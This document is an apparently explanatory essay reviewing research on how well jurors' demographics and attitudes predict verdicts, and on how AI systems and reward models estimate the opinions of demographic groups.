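- With the worst possible strikes, he would have used his six challenges on people who favored conviction, leaving 16.2 out of 22, or 73.6 percent.
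- His actual strikes removed 1.25 votes for conviction and 3.75 for acquittal, leaving 20.95 out of 23, or 91.1 percent.

He therefore raised the share from 79 percent to 91.1, when the most he could have achieved was 100:

(91.1 − 79) / (100 − 79) = 12.1 / 21 ≈ 0.58, or +58

If his strikes had lowered the share, the researchers would have divided the drop by the largest possible one, from 79 to 73.6.

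A lawyer's hit rate means little without a baseline, as the same trial also shows. The defense was right about all six people it removed, but most of the pool favored conviction, so six random strikes would have done equally well about 18 percent of the time. The prosecutor was right about three of the four people whose votes are known, but had a harder task, because only about a fifth of the pool favored acquittal.

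The table gives the scores for all 12 trials and the researchers' estimate of how much the two sides' challenges together changed the chance of conviction.

| Case | Main charge | Prosecutor | Defense | Change in chance of conviction (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft evasion | +23 | +46 | −18 | Acquitted |
| 2 | Concealing a bankrupt firm's money | −59 | +6 | −2 | Convicted |
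| 3 | Extortion | +44 | +30 | +1 | Acquitted |
| 4 | Buying a stolen television | −20 | +44 | −30 | Acquitted |
| 5 | Drugs | +31 | +48 | +3 | Convicted |
| 6 | Mail-order fraud | −61 | −11 | −13 | Acquitted |
| 7 | False loan applications | +9 | −10 | +5 | Convicted |
| 8 | Stolen cars | −32 | −62 | 0 | Convicted |
| 9 | Stolen checks | 0 | +12 | 0 | Hung jury |
| 10 | False tax returns | +58 | +46 | +8 | Convicted |
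| 11 | Delaying the mail | +62 | +36 | −15 | Acquitted |
| 12 | Extortion by a politician | −61 | +19 | −72 | Acquitted |

Prosecutors averaged −0.5, so their good and bad strikes roughly canceled out. Defense lawyers averaged +17.0. Individual scores varied by an average of 38 points around the prosecutors' mean and 25 around the defense's, and several lawyers would have done better to strike nobody. With so few trials and so much variation, even the defense average is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −4 to +38.

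To estimate how peremptory challenges affected verdicts, Zeisel and Diamond worked out who would have served without them. These were the first 12 people the judge had not dismissed for cause, or the first six in the one trial with a smaller jury. They estimated how this group would have voted on a first ballot, then used data from 225 earlier trials to convert the votes into a chance of conviction. The challenges made little difference in seven trials but lowered the chance of conviction by at least 13 percentage points in the other five. The largest drop was in Case 12, from 84 percent to 12 percent. The defense lawyer's score in that trial was an unremarkable +19, but the prosecutor's was −61. Challenges can therefore matter in a particular trial even if lawyers are poor at choosing whom to remove, because one side may do much worse than the other.

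These estimates are rough. In ten trials, the researchers knew how the real jury had divided on its first ballot but not how each juror had voted. In the other two, they had to guess the division from how long the jury deliberated. The 12 trials were not a random sample, and the shadow jurors knew that their votes would not send anyone to prison. This knowledge clearly affected a second shadow group, drawn from people who had not gone through individual questioning, in which 80 percent voted to convict. Among the removed jurors, 66 percent voted to convict, close to the 61 percent of real jurors who did, so the removed jurors probably took a similar view of the evidence.

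The low scores may be due as much to the questioning as to the lawyers. The judges asked most of the questions, which mainly covered addresses, occupations, family and previous jury service. The lawyers had to guess at attitudes from facts like these. Zeisel and Diamond concluded that the questioning had not given the lawyers enough information to identify prejudiced jurors. They also could not separate the lawyers' skill from luck, which would require following the same lawyers through many trials.

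### Statistics against intuition

Researchers at the University of Toledo compared the two approaches in an experiment published in 1980. They recruited 48 law students to act as defense lawyers and trained them in either conventional jury selection, which relies on intuition, or the statistical method. The students read a summary of one of four criminal cases, questioned prospective jurors from a group of 69 people taking evening courses, and picked those they thought most likely to acquit. The jurors then listened to a recording of the case and decided individually how guilty the defendant was. Overall, the statistical method had no advantage. It was better at identifying favorable jurors in cases where jurors' characteristics were strongly related to their verdicts, but the conventional method did better where those relationships were weak or absent.

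The method's value therefore depends on something a lawyer may not know in advance. Diamond (1990), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, reviewed the research and found that the method had modest success, but that no profile of a favorable juror worked from one case to the next. She also found that nobody had developed a way to identify the cases where the method would help. A survey can show which people already have opinions about a case, but not how they will react to the evidence.

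Cleary reports that jurors' demographic and personality traits explain at most 15 percent of the variance in verdicts, and concludes that selection can make little difference. But as with the 60–40 groups, traits that explain little of the variance can still improve predictions usefully. If two groups are the same size and jurors are evenly split between the two verdicts, group membership that explains 15 percent of the variance can predict at most about 69 percent of jurors' verdicts correctly, compared with 50 percent by guessing. A profile estimated from one case may be less accurate than that in the next.

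Lawyers' intuition is a low standard for the statistical method to beat. Cleary cites three studies by Olczak, Kaplan and Penrod (1991), in which trial attorneys were no better than undergraduates at selecting jurors. Lieberman's review, *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, finds that the statistical method may have some value, but that studies in the field have too many flaws to support a clear conclusion.

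### Three consultants and a random forest

*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared professional consultants with statistical models. The researchers recruited 410 mock jurors online for a case in which a fired employee sued a company for wrongful termination. The jurors answered questions about their backgrounds, experiences and attitudes, then read a summary of the case and chose the plaintiff, the defense or neither. The researchers trained the models on 273 of the jurors and kept the other 137 for testing.

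Three jury consultants read the questionnaires and the case materials and predicted which side each juror would favor. The researchers compared the consultants' majority prediction with the predictions of a random forest and a simpler model that predicts a juror's verdict from the verdicts of the most similar jurors in the training data.

| Method | Correct out of 137 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing "plaintiff" for everyone | 78 | 56.9% |
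| Consultants' majority vote | 95 | 69.3% |
| Most similar jurors | 109 | 79.6% |
| Random forest | 112 | 81.8% |

Murthy and colleagues do not report the majority baseline in the first row, but it can be worked out from their other results. The consultants correctly identified 75.6 percent of the jurors who sided with the plaintiff (recall), and 72.0 percent of their "plaintiff" predictions were correct (precision). Only one set of whole numbers fits these figures and the accuracy of 69.3 percent: 78 jurors favored the plaintiff, and the consultants identified 59 of them while wrongly predicting that 23 defense jurors would side with the plaintiff.

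The consultants therefore beat the baseline by about 12 points. They correctly identified 36 defense jurors whom the baseline got wrong, but misjudged 19 plaintiff jurors whom it got right. A difference that large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02). The random forest beat the baseline by twice as much.

The models had more information than the consultants. Murthy and colleagues describe the two as having identical information, and both were given the same questionnaires, but the models were also trained on the verdicts of 273 people in the same case. The consultants had no such examples, although in practice they can sometimes get them. The legal columnist David Lat (2024) describes mock trials for large cases in which consultants present the evidence to 50 to 100 local people and record their reactions. The study by Murthy and colleagues therefore shows what a model can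 do with several hundred known verdicts, but not how consultants would perform with the same data.

Adding demographic attributes such as race and gender to the jurors' attitudes did not improve either model. The random forest stayed at 81.8 percent and the simpler model at 79.6. This is evidence that group attributes contribute little once a model includes people's views on the issues in a case. The researchers did not report a model that used only demographics, so the result does not show how well demographics predict on their own. A test on 137 people could also miss a small benefit.

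Murthy and colleagues mislabel one of the most influential items in the random forest as demographic. The item measures jurors' opinions on whether employers should consider race as one of several factors in hiring and promotion, not the jurors' own race. Correcting the label strengthens their conclusion, since all 14 of the items they list as most important then measure attitudes.

The accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be in a real trial. The researchers left out everyone who chose neither side, and they do not report how many people that was. A lawyer in court has to predict undecided people too, and they may be the hardest to predict. The study also covers only one civil case, with jurors who read a summary online and never deliberated.

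### The consultants' defense

Consultants can fairly say that they do better than chance, at least in this case. They also say that they no longer work mainly from demographics, and according to Cleary's review, the methods in common use do depend more on attitudes and values than on race, age, sex or occupation. The American Society of Trial Consultants encourages this by forbidding its members to recommend strikes based on race or gender. But in defending themselves this way, consultants concede that group attributes are the weaker guide. If they succeed by asking people what they think about lawsuits and employers, their success is not evidence that group membership predicts those opinions.

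Consultants also argue that a questionnaire leaves out much of what they use in court, where they can ask follow-up questions, notice hesitation and check what jurors have posted online. In Donald Trump's hush-money trial, Lat reports, some prospective jurors said they could be impartial, but their social media posts suggested otherwise. Such information about an individual could well improve a prediction. Impressions of a person's manner are harder to assess. Robert Hirschhorn, a consultant with 40 years of experience, told Lat that only 20 or 30 percent of his method was science and the rest instinct. The lawyers in Zeisel and Diamond's experiment also saw the jurors in person and scored poorly, although they had much less information than a consultant has in a major trial.

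Other defenders argue that clients would not pay so much for advice that didn't work. Lat says hiring a firm costs from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. But firms also prepare witnesses, test arguments and design exhibits, so a client may get good value even if the predictions about jurors are poor. Diamond found that scientific selection makes lawyers and their clients more confident, which is another reason people might pay for it.

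Firms' own records cannot settle how often jurors were picked correctly. A report by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, warned that trial lawyers have an interest in playing up their successes and playing down their failures, which makes jury selection hard to study. Heise and Heise (2026), in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, suggest that clients use their contracts to address concerns about the integrity and transparency of consultants' research. They add that law schools would have to train lawyers to judge the studies they buy.

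## Does the makeup of a jury change the verdict even if single jurors are hard to predict?

Court records offer a better test than a consulting firm's own files, because many courts draw their jury pools at random. Researchers can compare trials that differ, on average, only in who was in the pool. Several such studies have found that the makeup of the pool changes the conviction rate, sometimes by more than 15 percentage points.

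### Pools drawn at random

In Florida, a jury administrator summons people for a particular week. For each case, the administrator picks a random subset of those who appear and sends them to the courtroom in random order. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) describes this process as typical of many states. By chance, some Black defendants get an all-white pool and others get a pool with one or two Black members. On average, both groups of defendants face similar charges, evidence and judges. If their conviction rates differ by more than chance would explain, the makeup of the pools is the likely cause. Comparing the final juries would be less convincing, because lawyers help choose them and may choose differently when the evidence is weak.

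Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, compared verdicts in two Florida counties, Sarasota and Lake. Juries drawn from all-white jury pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member, even if that person never sat on the jury.

Someone in the jury pool who isn't seated can still affect the verdict through the lawyers' challenges. A prosecutor who expects Black jurors to favor a Black defendant may use a challenge on the only Black member of the pool, which leaves one fewer for other people he distrusts. One of them may then end up on the jury, so even an all-white jury from that pool may be friendlier to the defendant than a jury from an all-white pool. The 16-point gap therefore measures the effect of the pool's makeup after both sides have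 used their challenges, and doesn't show how any Black juror would have voted.

Flanagan (2018), in *Race, Gender, and Juries*, found related effects in felony trials in North Carolina. Juries drawn from pools with more white men convicted Black male defendants more often relative to white male defendants, while those drawn from pools with more Black men were more likely to acquit defendants of every race. Prosecutors' challenges also raised the conviction rate when the defendant was a Black man. In Zeisel and Diamond's experiment, by contrast, prosecutors gained nothing on average from their challenges.

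Hoekstra and Street studied sex instead of race in *The Effect of Own-Gender Juries on Conviction Rates* (2018), with data from two other Florida counties. They also used the random order of people in each jury pool, since those near the front are more likely to serve. When the expected share of jurors of the defendant's own sex rose by about 10 percentage points, convictions on drug charges fell by 18 percentage points. They found no evidence of an effect for other charges, and there is no obvious reason drug cases should differ.

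All of these results depend on the draw being random in practice. Kostyshak and Sukhatme checked this in the county they studied by comparing traits of the pools with traits of the cases, which should be unrelated if the draw is random. Nine of their 96 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance. But the differences were very small, and adjusting for them didn't change the main results.

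### Makeup against evidence

Comparing random jury pools can show that makeup matters, but not how much it matters compared with the evidence. Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences*, tried to measure the effects of both. They used questionnaires that jurors, judges and lawyers had filled in for 351 felony trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. They had to leave out many of the trials because the answers were incomplete.

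The researchers first compared jurors who had heard the same case and rated its evidence from 1 (strongly favoring the prosecution) to 7 (strongly favoring the defense). Black jurors rated it about 0.25 to 0.35 points closer to the defense than other jurors did, although the difference was statistically clear only for some combinations of defendant and victim. Religious jurors rated it about 0.15 points closer to the prosecution, and each additional $10,000 of income moved the rating 0.03 points in the same direction. Differences this small are little help in predicting any one juror's view.

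The differences between whole juries were larger. Juries with higher average incomes or more religious members acquitted on fewer counts. Juries with more Black members convicted on fewer counts, mainly when both the defendant and the victim were Black. Lehmann and Smith associate a $10,000 rise in a jury's average income with 64 percent fewer acquittals. That approximation works only for small changes, and the exact drop from the same coefficient is 1 − e^(−0.64), or 47 percent. The estimate also comes from a model with many variables and only 93 trials. In a model of 165 trials that leaves out the lawyers' characteristics, the drop is about 13 percent, which could be due to chance.

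To compare jury makeup with evidence, they used the judge's rating of which side the evidence favored. They write in their introduction that strengthening the evidence by one standard deviation (1.36 points on a seven-point scale) has the same effect on acquittals as replacing four Black jurors with non-Black jurors on a jury of twelve. But in their detailed calculation, replacing three to six jurors is equivalent to a change of two standard deviations, so one standard deviation is worth one and a half to three jurors. Evidence still counts for much more than any one juror's race, but by the second calculation, replacing a few jurors can offset a substantial difference in evidence.

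Jury makeup and the judge's opinion of the evidence and its complexity also accounted for fairly similar shares of the variation that the model explained. The shares were 39 and 43 percent for convictions, and 33 and 44 percent for acquittals. They are not comparable with Cleary's figure of at most 15 percent, which is a share of all the variation in verdicts.

Because lawyers had already shaped these juries, Lehmann and Smith had to adjust for the lawyers' experience, the questioning and many features of each case. They may have missed something, especially since their result for age conflicts with that of a second study by Anwar and colleagues, which used randomly drawn pools. Lehmann and Smith found that older juries convicted on fewer counts, while Anwar and colleagues found that older pools convicted more often. Lehmann and Smith suggest that Anwar and colleagues mistook an effect of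 income for one of age, since older people tend to earn more. That is possible, but Lehmann and Smith's own study has no random draw to guard against this kind of error.

The survey also shows which jurors lawyers wanted. Before learning the verdict, each lawyer rated how adequate the jury selection had been, which Lehmann and Smith treat as a measure of satisfaction with the jury. Prosecutors were more satisfied with richer juries and defense lawyers with poorer ones, so both sides seem to have judged the effect of income correctly. Defense lawyers also strongly preferred women. The prosecutor in Rodney Smith's trial likewise believed that women favor the defense, but the data give this belief little support. Individual women leaned slightly toward the prosecution, and juries with more women were at most slightly more lenient. Neither side had a clear preference about religiousness, perhaps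 because lawyers could not easily observe it. The results for race were too imprecise to interpret.

### When the defense runs out of challenges

These studies can test only traits that someone has recorded, such as race or income. During voir dire, lawyers also notice jurors' clothes, their annoyance at a question or their reluctance to make eye contact. Kostyshak and Sukhatme used the number of challenges lawyers made as an indirect sign of what they had noticed. Each side in a Florida trial gets three challenges for a misdemeanor, six for most felonies and ten if the defendant could receive a life sentence. A lawyer who distrusts many people in the pool will probably use them all, and one who likes the pool may stop early.

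The researchers compared 185 cases in which the defense used every challenge with 125 in which it stopped one short. The share of pending charges that ended in conviction was about 12 percentage points higher when the defense had used every challenge. The difference was 18 to 20 points for Black defendants and a statistically insignificant 4 to 7 points for other defendants, but the sample was too small to establish that the effect differs by race.

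An extra challenge should help the defense, so a higher conviction rate needs an explanation. Kostyshak and Sukhatme conclude that the lawyers who ran out of challenges had drawn more hostile jury pools and recognized it. If lawyers had removed people at random, the number of challenges they used would be unrelated to how hostile the pool was. The researchers found no significant effect in the same comparison for prosecutors. But prosecutors used all their challenges in only about a sixth of cases, compared with nearly a third for the defense, so the limit may have constrained them less.

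The gap stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for the pool's race, sex, average age, estimated income and party registration. This suggests that lawyers were detecting differences between people in the same groups, such as two white men of 30. But the adjustment used averages for whole pools of about 42 people, while the jury comes from those near the front of the line. Lawyers might still have been reacting to the race or sex of the people in the first 20 seats.

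The causal claim assumes that the two sets of cases were alike in everything that affects the outcome except their juries. It would fail if weak lawyers, or lawyers with weak cases, were more likely to use every challenge. Kostyshak and Sukhatme adjusted for the charges, the types of evidence in the police affidavits, the judge, and the lawyers' experience and law schools, and the result held. They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist, by comparing defendants one challenge short of the limit with those two short. Conviction rates were almost the same in both groups.

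The placebo test makes it less likely that weak cases explain the result, but doesn't rule that out. The group that reached the limit includes every lawyer who wanted to remove at least that many people. If lawyers with very weak cases wanted to remove ten people but could remove only six, they would all be in this group, and the conviction rate could jump at the limit because their cases were weak.

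Even if the assumption holds, the study doesn't show how often lawyers are right about a single juror. A lawyer who is slightly better than chance at judging each person can form a fairly reliable impression of 42 people as a group, because many of the errors cancel out.

### Why traits predict jurors so poorly

Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries published between 1955 and 1999. They concluded that few if any juror traits are good predictors of the verdict a juror prefers, and that the effects that do exist are weak and inconsistent. The best-known estimate is that jurors' traits explain 5 to 15 percent of the variance in verdicts. The upper end of the range matches Cleary's maximum. Jury researchers usually credit the range to a 1990 review by Fulero and Penrod. Devine and colleagues cite that review for the weak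 and inconsistent effects but give no percentage. The range is a rough guide at best, because the share explained will vary with the case and the traits measured.

One reason for the inconsistency is that the same trait can have opposite effects in different cases. Devine and colleagues found that juries tend to favor defendants who resemble them when the evidence is weak, but can be harsher on them when guilt is clear. In a mock-jury experiment by Chadee (1996), jurors on mostly white juries were more likely than those on mostly Black juries to vote against a Black defendant when the evidence was weak, but jurors on mostly Black juries were harsher when it was strong. If a researcher combined equal numbers of both kinds of case, the effects could cancel out and race would seem not to matter. This may also explain why Diamond found no profile of a favorable juror that worked from one case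 to the next.

General attitudes do only a little better than demographics. Narby, Cutler and Moran (1993), as summarized by Devine and colleagues, reviewed 20 studies of how jurors' authoritarianism relates to their preferred verdicts. The correlation was 0.11 for the traditional measure of authoritarianism and 0.19 for one that concerns the legal system. Squaring these gives 1.2 and 3.6 percent of the variance, so even the better measure explains slightly less than group membership does in the 60–40 example.

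Attitudes about the issue in the case look more useful. In one experiment, researchers grouped mock jurors by their opinions about men accused of rape, and the juries most sympathetic to such defendants convicted significantly less often. In another, juries limited to people willing to impose the death penalty imposed it 21 percent of the time, while juries without that restriction never did. Devine and colleagues considered the death penalty the only topic with enough research on jurors' attitudes to support firm conclusions. Murthy and colleagues' finding that demographics added nothing to predictions based on attitudes also suggests that attitudes are more useful.

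The strength of the evidence had much larger effects. In the experiments that Devine and colleagues reviewed, strong evidence typically raised conviction rates by 24 to 70 percentage points compared with weak evidence. But the evidence doesn't settle every case. In one study of civil trials, plaintiffs won damages in 85 percent of cases where the judge thought the evidence favored them, 62 percent where the judge thought it was balanced and 37 percent where the judge thought it favored the defendant.

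### How small leanings add up

Small differences between individual jurors can produce large differences between juries. Devine and colleagues describe interviews with jurors from 225 trials, in which the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. The chance that at least seven of twelve jurors initially favor conviction is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the jury convicts. If jurors make up their minds independently, that estimate depends on their individual leanings as follows.

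| Evidence | Each juror's chance of favoring conviction | Chance that at least 7 of 12 do |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 39% |
| Balanced | 60% | 67% |
| Strong | 80% | 98% |
| Strong | 90% | More than 99.9% |

A jury's makeup can greatly affect the verdict in close cases, even though the evidence decides most others. When the evidence is balanced, a 10-point difference between jurors becomes a 28-point difference between juries, but when the evidence is strong, the same difference changes the outcome by only about 2 points.

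Two juries rarely differ this completely. If each of twelve jurors has a 50 percent chance of favoring conviction, replacing four of them with people who have a 60 percent chance raises the chance of a majority for conviction from 39 to 48 percent. A lawyer who predicted that any one of those four replacements would favor conviction would still be wrong 40 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the true effect in drug cases is probably smaller than the 18 points Hoekstra and Street estimated. On a Florida jury of six, 10 percentage points is 0.6 of a juror. If the other five jurors are evenly divided on average, replacing a certain vote to convict with a certain vote to acquit removes a majority for conviction about 31 percent of the time, which comes to about 19 points for 0.6 of a juror. An 18-point effect would therefore require a juror's sex to decide nearly every vote, unless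 deliberation greatly magnifies the difference.

Small tendencies also add up across trials. If 1,000 Black defendants faced all-white jury pools like those in Sarasota and Lake counties, a 16-point gap in conviction rates would mean 160 more convictions than among 1,000 comparable white defendants. Nobody could identify the 160 additional convictions or the jurors responsible for them.

Lawyers may gain less from these tendencies than you would expect from the numbers, because the other side can strike jurors too. In a 2009 study of 277 civil trials, Diamond and colleagues found that lawyers' strikes were related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but according to Kostyshak and Sukhatme, the two sides' strikes tended to cancel out.

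## How do AI systems turn group membership into a guess about values?

A language model can immediately estimate how a county's young Democrats would vote as jurors, whereas jury consultants had to survey the county first. The model can do this because it has learned from text which opinions tend to go with which descriptions of people. Developers can use that knowledge as it is, or train the model further on answers from members of a group. A model may also react to a user's group when nobody has asked it to.

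### A backstory and an unfinished sentence

A language model computes a probability for each word that could come next, given the words so far. After "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) applied the same principle to people in *Out of One, Many*. They turned individual records from American surveys into short first-person "backstories" and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue each one.

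In their first study, the backstories gave each person's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. One described a young, upper-class white man who was conservative and a strong Republican. It ended with a prompt for four words that describe Democrats, and GPT-3 supplied "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The descriptions were coarse. Anyone over 60 was described as "very old", which would include the Texan whose daughter wants a loan, and a person with an income of $40,000 was described as "poor".

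The second study predicted votes. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers added up the probabilities of all the words that pointed to Donald Trump, did the same for Hillary Clinton, and ignored all other words. They then rescaled the two totals to add up to 100 percent. For example, totals of 30 percent for Trump and 20 percent for Clinton would become 60 and 40. The researchers counted a Trump share above 50 percent as a Trump vote, so everyone with the same backstory got the same vote.

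To estimate the result for a whole population, they took the backstories from a representative survey:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here P(B) is the share of people with backstory B, which comes from the survey, and P(V | B) is the probability of vote V given that backstory, which comes from the model. Taking P(B) from the survey corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, but it can't correct errors in the model's estimates of how people with a given backstory vote.

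Besides group attributes, these backstories included attitudes such as party, ideology and feelings about the American flag. Party was the most useful single item. In 2016 the predicted vote matched the real one for 97 percent of strong partisans but only 62 percent of independents who leaned toward neither party. Argyle and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to reproduce the spread of answers in a group, and did not claim that it could simulate a specific individual.

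### Why the answers may not add up to a person

A simulated respondent has to give a single answer. The program can either choose the most likely answer every time or draw one at random, with likelier answers drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. When Argyle and colleagues set the temperature close to zero and had GPT-3 guess respondents' race from their other answers, GPT-3 guessed "white" every time.

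Random draws can restore the spread of answers to each question but still produce combinations of answers that nobody in the group gives. Suppose half of a group supports both gun control and a carbon tax, and the other half opposes both. If a model draws the two answers separately, using only the 50 percent support for each policy, about half of its simulated respondents will support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the real group does. With ten such questions, only about one simulated respondent in 500 would give a combination found in the group. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) write in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that most researchers have asked questions separately in this way.

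One remedy is to put earlier answers into the prompt so later answers can depend on them. Kumagae and Kaneko included up to three. Argyle and colleagues, in their third study, gave GPT-3 a real person's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. The associations between questions were close to the real ones. But each prediction relied on eleven answers from a real person, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 could invent a coherent respondent from age, race and sex alone.

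Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not produce enough variety either. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 Europeans from descriptions that included personal values as well as group attributes. Among the real people, these descriptions explained 19 percent of the variance in answers. In two language models, the descriptions produced variation equal to 62 and 47 percent of the human variance. Repeating a question added variation equal to only 12 percent of the human variance that the descriptions left unexplained.

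### Training on a group's choices

Prompting uses only what a model already associates with a group. To add evidence from the group itself, developers can collect its members' ratings of chatbot responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then tune the chatbot toward higher scores. If all the raters come from one country, the scores reflect that country's preferences.

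The input to a reward model is a prompt and a response, and the output is a number, r. For two responses A and B, a standard formula turns the scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

p(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6, the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 60 percent of the time.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The researchers started from a general reward model and trained it on ratings of chatbot responses by people in each country. They also tried training only on the choices that contradicted the general model, since these might show what was distinctive about a country. Their final method kept a filtered set of choices but gave less weight to those that contradicted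 the general model most strongly. The table shows how often each version picked the response that the raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries. Random guessing would be right half the time on all choices.

| Training | All choices | Choices distinctive of the country |
|---|---|---|
| General model only | 58.6% | – |
| All of the country's choices | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only choices that contradict the general model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
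| Final method | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training on a country's own ratings improved accuracy by less than four points on average, and in South Africa it lowered accuracy by about two. A model trained only on the choices that set a country apart (third row) predicted those choices well but did worse than chance on the country's choices as a whole, because it exaggerated the country's differences. Most of what Chileans prefer in a chatbot's response is probably what other people prefer too.

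A country also contains many smaller groups, and deciding how finely to divide it is a practical form of the reference class problem that a developer must face. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that small clusters of raters provide too little data, while large ones can hide differences between subgroups.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, tried to get around the shortage of data by training on many groups at once. They added a small prediction module to a language model. In each round of training, they gave the module a random group's real answers to some survey questions and trained it to predict the group's answers to the rest. After training, the module could use 15 or 20 example answers to estimate the views of a group that wasn't in the training data. For instance, given a few of American Hindus' answers, it would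 estimate the percentage who would choose each option in a question about climate change.

Across 22 American groups, some defined by political ideology, the module's predictions scored about 7 percent higher than the next best method's on a measure of similarity to the real spread. The two language models in the study were less accurate with the same kind of examples directly in the prompt than with no information about the group. Both models are now old, so newer ones may use examples better.

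### A jury chosen by the designer

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, borrowed the idea of a jury to decide whose judgment a classifier should follow. Their example was software that detects toxic comments online. People often disagree about what is toxic, and ordinary training tends to favor the majority's view. In jury learning, the designer chooses the entire makeup of a simulated jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals, whereas a lawyer in voir dire can only remove people.

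The system then works as follows.

1. It draws 12 real annotators who fit the description from a database of 17,280 people, most of whom had rated about 20 comments each.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate a new comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), using the text of the comment, the annotator's groups and the annotator's own past ratings.
3. It averages the 12 predictions into a verdict.
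4. It repeats the process with other annotators who fit the same description, and reports the median verdict.

In a sample output, eight of twelve jurors, including a white liberal woman, call the comment toxic, while a South Asian conservative woman disagrees. The output also shows that 85 percent of juries with the same specified makeup would reach the same verdict, so the designer can see how much the verdict depends on which members of each group are chosen.

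Group membership determines who is chosen for the jury, but it only partly predicts how each juror votes. Gordon and colleagues tested how much a person's groups and individual record each helped to predict their ratings. With no information about the annotator, the average error was 0.90 points on the five-level scale. Adding groups, including political affiliation, reduced it to 0.81, and adding the individual's own record reduced it to 0.61. Groups therefore supplied about a third of the total improvement, even though they were added first and so were credited with any improvement that either kind of information could have provided.

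The predictions were more accurate for panels than for individuals, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. The error for the average rating of ten annotators was 0.27. The system relies on past ratings, so it would have little information besides group membership about someone who has never rated a comment.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries with nearly three times the share of non-white members found in the original data, which changed 14 percent of the classifications. Designers can also match the jury to the topic, for example by adding women when a comment mentions #MeToo. Accuracy figures can't be used to decide whether they should, since that depends on whose opinion ought to count.

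### Keeping only the people who agree

Another approach is to train a model to predict an answer directly from a demographic profile. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built profiles from 11 attributes in the World Values Survey, including country, age, sex, religion, education, occupation and income. The data covered ten countries and 16 questions, on subjects such as the importance of work, trust in the police and happiness.

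The prompt instructs the model to play a person with a given profile, reason about how each attribute bears on the question, weigh the options and choose one. Training rewards the model when its choice matches the real respondent's. In one example, the respondent was a highly educated, non-religious Chinese woman, and the question was whether making her parents proud had been one of her main goals in life. An untrained model wrongly inferred that someone with her education and lack of religion would reject her family's expectations. The trained model reasoned that independence and honoring one's parents go together in Confucian culture, and it answered correctly. Both models relied on a generalization about a group, and the trained model's happened to fit her.

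Before training, Zhu and colleagues removed the cases in which people with identical profiles disagreed. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of people with that profile who gave answer y. The entropy is zero only if they all gave the same answer. If even one person differed, the researchers dropped that question for everyone with the profile, which removed about 9 percent of the samples.

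The filter is supposed to leave profiles with high consensus, but only about a third of the samples shared a profile with anyone else. A person with a unique profile has nobody to disagree with, so her entropy is zero and her answers pass automatically. This would happen to the Texan if nobody else in the survey had her 11 attributes. If both percentages refer to the same pool, roughly three-quarters of the samples left after filtering were never tested for consensus.

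The filter removes variation within groups wherever the survey reached enough people to reveal it, so profiles with more respondents are also more likely to be dropped. Suppose 80 percent of people with a certain profile would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If the survey reached two of them, they would agree 68 percent of the time and stay in the data. If it reached ten, all ten would agree only about 11 percent of the time.

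The largest model trained with DVMap chose the respondent's answer from three to five options 48.6 percent of the time on profiles that did not appear in training. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without this training, scored 48.5 percent. These figures don't show how much the profiles helped, because Zhu and colleagues compared DVMap only with other language models and not with the majority baseline. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary respondents, because the test, like the training, used filtered data that excluded known disagreements between demographic twins.

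Accuracy fell sharply on questions that divided people more (a correlation of −0.86 with entropy). The method therefore works best when most people give the same answer, which is when a profile is least needed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles capture social roles, not individuals with their own experiences.

### Several opinions inside each group

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models disagreement within groups. Its method estimates how a country's population would answer a question, without using any survey answers. For a question about vaccination, a language model first selects the attributes that seem relevant, always including age and sex. The program combines these attributes into groups, such as older religious women without a degree, and removes implausible combinations. A language model then describes a typical member of each group and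 writes several perspectives that people in the group might hold. For each perspective, a model gives a probability for every possible answer.

The method averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups. For group i with m perspectives, the predicted share choosing answer o is

D_i(o) = (1/m) Σ P_ij(o)

where P_ij(o) is the probability of that answer under perspective j. DVMap would give every woman in the group the same answer, but this method might predict that 60 percent of them trust a vaccine and 40 percent do not.

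Wu and colleagues tested the method on survey questions from 131 countries. Its predictions were 8 to 26 percent closer to the real spread of answers than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that assigns a single spread of answers to each broad community. They measured closeness with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two spreads match.

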